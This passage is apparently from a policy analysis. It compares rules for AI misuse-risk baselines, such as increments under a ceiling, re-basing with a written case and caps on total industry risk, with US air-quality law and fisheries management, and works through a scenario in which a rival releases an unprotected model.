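We have little evidence so far of how the approval rule works. It applies only when Anthropic thinks the industry's risk is high. In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was low, so Anthropic did not need to rely on its rivals' behaviour in that part of the assessment. The review does show that outsiders can challenge a Risk Report, at least if they have METR's access to unpublished material.

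OpenAI must announce any decision to lower a safeguard because of a rival, and must stay more protective than the rival. Its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders. OpenAI may also redact or summarise what it publishes about its safety decisions. If an announcement left out the evidence, outsiders would know that a safeguard had changed but not whether the change was justified.

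### Re-basing with a written case

A fixed baseline can become outdated, so a rule against ever changing it would eventually cause trouble. A rule could instead allow a change only after someone publishes a case for it, much as some fisheries scientists want evidence on four questions before managers accept a regime shift.

American air law has a demanding procedure for a similar decision, moving an area from Class II to Class III, which raises its increment for fine particles from 4 to 8. The state must first publish an analysis of the effects on health, the environment, the economy, society and energy, and hold a public hearing. The governor and local governments representing a majority of the residents must approve the change. If the area includes federal land, the state must also publish any disagreement with the official who manages that land and explain why it went ahead.

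Stensvaag proposes similar openness for the baseline. Officials who need to recalculate it should say so and publish a revised ceiling with the new baseline. That would prevent a baseline from changing through a technical decision that few people notice, as happened in the Tennessee example.

An AI company that wants to raise its baseline should show why the newer tools no longer add danger. If it raised the baseline from 5% to 30% and kept a 10-point margin, its reference point would rise from 15% to 40%. If society is willing to accept a 15% success rate, defences such as DNA screening would have to stop 1 − 15/40, or 62.5%, of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The company would need evidence that they do, and showing that everyone already has the newer tools would not be enough.

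Anthropic has part of such a procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose policy changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company records the differences. But Anthropic has no set test that a new baseline must pass, and it dropped the years 2018 to 2024 from its AI research threshold without such a test. A company can also avoid having to justify a new baseline by writing "currently available tools" into its threshold, because that baseline moves even when the wording stays the same.

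### A cap on total risk

A cap would limit the combined risk from all developers, much as fisheries managers set a total catch and divide it among the boats.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists the build-up of risk across developers as an unsolved problem in how companies measure risk. Safety limits in other industries do not always account for this kind of build-up either. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits apply to each plant, so the total risk can grow as operators build more plants.

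Suppose a regulator caps the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and divides it equally among five developers whose risks are independent. Each may have a risk of at most

1 − 0.99^(1/5),

or about 0.2%. If a sixth developer arrives, each share falls to about 0.17%, and the first five must become safer although nothing about their models has changed. A regulator could instead let the first developers keep their shares, as early applicants do under the Clean Air Act, but this would protect established companies from competition.

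Nobody can yet tell a developer with a 0.2% risk from one with a 0.4% risk, so a company could get around the cap with an optimistic estimate. It could also move to a country without a cap. The regulator would also have to judge how likely developers are to fail together and how to combine different kinds of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a model unacceptable overall.

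A cap on misuse could be simpler, because attackers can choose the best tool. The regulator could limit the share of novices who succeed using whatever tools they can get, and measure that share directly. This would keep the air-quality rule's ceiling but not its increments.

### Leaving the industry's releases out of the baseline

If the baseline never includes developers' models, no company can make the next threshold easier to pass by releasing a model. California's exclusion for public information already works roughly this way.

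Deciding what belongs in the baseline is difficult. Stensvaag shows that air regulators may have to divide the emissions of a single factory. What the factory emitted before the baseline date belongs to the baseline, while an increase from longer working hours may use up part of the increment. A search engine would need a similar division, since its links could belong in an AI baseline but its AI-written answers could not.

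The rule may also make a company pay for safeguards that achieve little because attackers can use a rival's model. That cost is easier to justify if the rule also applies to the rival.

### Who would have to measure what

| Rule | What someone must estimate | Who could do it | Can anyone do it yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increments under a ceiling | Success without AI and with the best available tools | A regulator or shared testing body | Partly, but small trials give wide margins of error |
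| Comparison of safety | Success with safeguards on, for the new model and the reference | Developers with outside testers | Partly for a company's own model, rarely for a rival's |
| Disclosure and approval | Total risk from the industry and the strength of rivals' safeguards | Company staff, with the board and outside reviewers checking | Only as a judgement |
| Re-basing with a written case | Share of attempts that defences stop | Specialists in biosecurity or computer security | For some defences, such as DNA screening, but not for all of them together |
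| Cap on total risk | Yearly chance of catastrophe from every developer, and how often they would fail together | A regulator with access to all of them | No |
| Baseline without the industry's releases | Success with no modern AI | Researchers running controlled trials | Roughly, but it gets harder as AI use spreads |

A regulator would also have to choose the ceiling or the cap, because trial results cannot determine it. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, while AI companies mostly write their own thresholds.

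### A rival releases an unprotected model

Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI. A careful company sells a model that would raise the success rate to 38% without safeguards, but its safeguards limit the rate to 12%. A rival then publishes the weights of an equally capable model with no safeguards. The careful company considers dropping its own safeguards, and it has a successor ready that would raise the rate to 47% without them.

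OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival would limit almost nothing here, because any safeguard is more protective than none. Any real limit would have to come from its condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise. In the earlier example of 100 attackers, dropping the safeguards led to between 8 and 13 more successful attacks, so a company that made this estimate honestly should probably keep them. Under Anthropic's policy, the company would have to acknowledge that the absolute risk was significant, but its board and the Trust could still approve the successor.

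The outcome of a safety comparison depends on which model is the reference. The successor's safeguards must keep success at 12% if the reference is the careful company's current model. If the reference is the rival's model, success may reach 38%, and the safeguards need to stop only about a fifth of the successes.

The company might also ask to raise its baseline to 38%. With a 10-point margin, its reference point would be 48%, and the successor, at 47%, would pass without safeguards. The company would first have to show that defences now stop about 69% of successful attempts, which the rival's release doesn't prove. If the baseline excludes the industry's own models, it stays at 5%, the successor's gain is 42 points, and the company must apply safeguards to the successor. In both cases the careful company keeps its safeguards, but attackers can still use the rival's model.

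A ceiling or a cap could prevent the harm if the rival needed permission before publishing. With a ceiling of 25%, the regulator would refuse. But once the weights are public, the regulator cannot lower the figure by restricting the careful company. It can forbid further additions and try to improve defences, or it can raise the ceiling, which would reward the release.

The rival may also be in another country. American air law partly addresses pollution from abroad. After a public hearing and with EPA's approval, a governor may leave new foreign sources out of the increment calculation, so that a plant across the border does not use up local factories' allowance. The national standard still applies to all pollution, wherever it comes from. With the same arrangement for AI, a foreign release would not use up domestic developers' increment, but at 38% they would already be over the ceiling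 and would not be allowed to add to the danger.
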